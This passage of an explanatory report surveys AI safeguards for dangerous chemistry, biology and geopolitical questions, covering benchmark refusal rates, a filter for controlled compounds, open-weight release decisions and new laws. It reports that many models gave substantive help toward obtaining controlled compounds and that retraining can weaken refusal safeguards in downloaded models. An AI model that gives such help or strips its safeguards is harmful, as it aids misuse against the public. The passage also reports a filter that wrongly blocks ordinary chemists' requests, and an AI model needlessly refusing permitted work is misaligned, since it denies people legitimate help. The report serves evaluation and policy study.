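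A low score may still meet the company's own standards. Marshall and colleagues think ordinary users should get no answer to the dual-use research questions, but another developer may deliberately answer some of them. The scoring also does not fully fit safe-completions. An answer with only general information counts as a refusal, but one that gives some of the requested details counts as help, even if it leaves out the most dangerous ones.

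The test doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or useful. It uses single questions that don't try to bypass the safeguards, so even a high-scoring model's safeguards might still fail in a longer conversation. Several AI companies helped pay for the test's development but had no say in the questions or the analysis.

### ChemGuard-MS and controlled compounds

The findings in chemistry are different. Shao and colleagues tested 22 models on 100 controlled or otherwise risky compounds and 200 reference compounds that had been inactive in toxicity tests. Of the answers about the risky compounds, 74.8% gave substantive help with making, preparing or obtaining them, and 22.1% were explicit refusals. For the reference compounds, the figures were 90.5% and 6.1%.

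The models often recognised that a compound was legally controlled, but this made little difference to whether they gave practical help. They helped 73.2% of the time when they had mentioned the controls in answer to a separate question and 77.8% of the time when they had not, a gap that chance could easily explain. Recognising a controlled substance and withholding instructions for it seem to be largely separate abilities.

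Most of the compounds in the researchers' wider collection are medicines and recreational drugs, and even partial help counted, so these results don't mean that models will help with chemical weapons three-quarters of the time. The developers also rank in a different order than in BioTIER, and some models that are strict about dangerous biology helped with nearly every controlled compound. Their developers designed the strongest safeguards for weapons that could cause mass death, and those safeguards mostly don't cover illegal drugs.

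ChemGuard-MS, the filter that Shao and colleagues built, blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain risky compounds and held the rest for human review. It let through 98.3% of requests for descriptions or safety advice. But it blocked or held about a quarter of requests to make or obtain reference compounds, which would annoy many working chemists.

### Why open-weight models escape most limits

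Most of these measures work only if questions pass through the company's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, a fallback or an account that the company could suspend. The developer can't recall the model if someone discovers a danger later. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but further training can weaken it, as Shao and colleagues note. The developer's main remaining choices are what to leave out of the training data and whether to release the model.

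Developers have used different standards for that last decision. Before releasing a model for writing computer code, Meta compared it with three open-weight models that people could already download. The new model did no better on biology and chemistry tests, so Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that it adds no serious danger. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, so it did not test the model after retraining it for harmful purposes. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and found that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology.

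OpenAI's test is more convincing because one expert can retrain a model and share the result with people who could not have retrained it themselves. Meta's code model is small and probably adds little danger, but the same assumption would be hard to defend for a much stronger model.

The strictest open-weight model tested in BioTIER, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the restricted questions. A persistent user would gain little by trying several models, because the most permissive one alone answered 95.2%. Marshall and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same is true of biology, the limits on a model like Fable 5 mostly delay wide access to its abilities. Governments and laboratories could use that time to prepare.

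### Are there comparable limits for geopolitics?

The companies' policies contain almost nothing comparable for geopolitical questions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks in April 2025 and now relies on its usage rules instead. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A detailed answer about a country's army or elections would not reach that threshold.

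Companies also set some limits outside these policies. In 2024 Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer and referred users to its search engine. Developers also train models to present several sides of a political dispute, which affects an answer's balance more than its depth. Most enforcement happens after a chatbot has answered, when investigators such as Anthropic's look for patterns of abuse.

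Part of the reason is that few single answers about geopolitics could lead directly to mass death. It is also much harder to say what a filter should block. A briefing on naval movements may serve a journalist, a student or a hostile navy. The company would also have to decide which accounts of a war are acceptable, and a strict filter could seriously damage public debate.

### What the law requires

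The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it promise to define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's tests and safeguards. The risks they must assess include chemical and biological weapons. They also include harmful manipulation, so the code has some bearing on political uses.

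OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The most powerful open-weight models have to meet the safety duties too, although their developers can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

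California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a policy for catastrophic risks, and to report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The old dispute about what chatbots add to published sources is therefore now also a legal one, and the law leaves unclear whether gathering and explaining scattered facts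 makes an answer substantially different.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on published policies and incident reports. Companies must report most incidents within 72 hours. The final law is closer to California's than an earlier version, which would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

These laws make it harder for a company to change its limits in secret or ignore its own policy. They do not set the amount of detail a chatbot may give about a virus or a poison, so two companies with very different limits could both comply.

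Federal testing in the United States is done mainly under agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government specialists test models before release, but don't give them a general power to approve or reject a model. The government can still intervene after a release, as it did with the export controls on Fable and Mythos, which it imposed under trade law that Congress didn't write to regulate chatbot answers.
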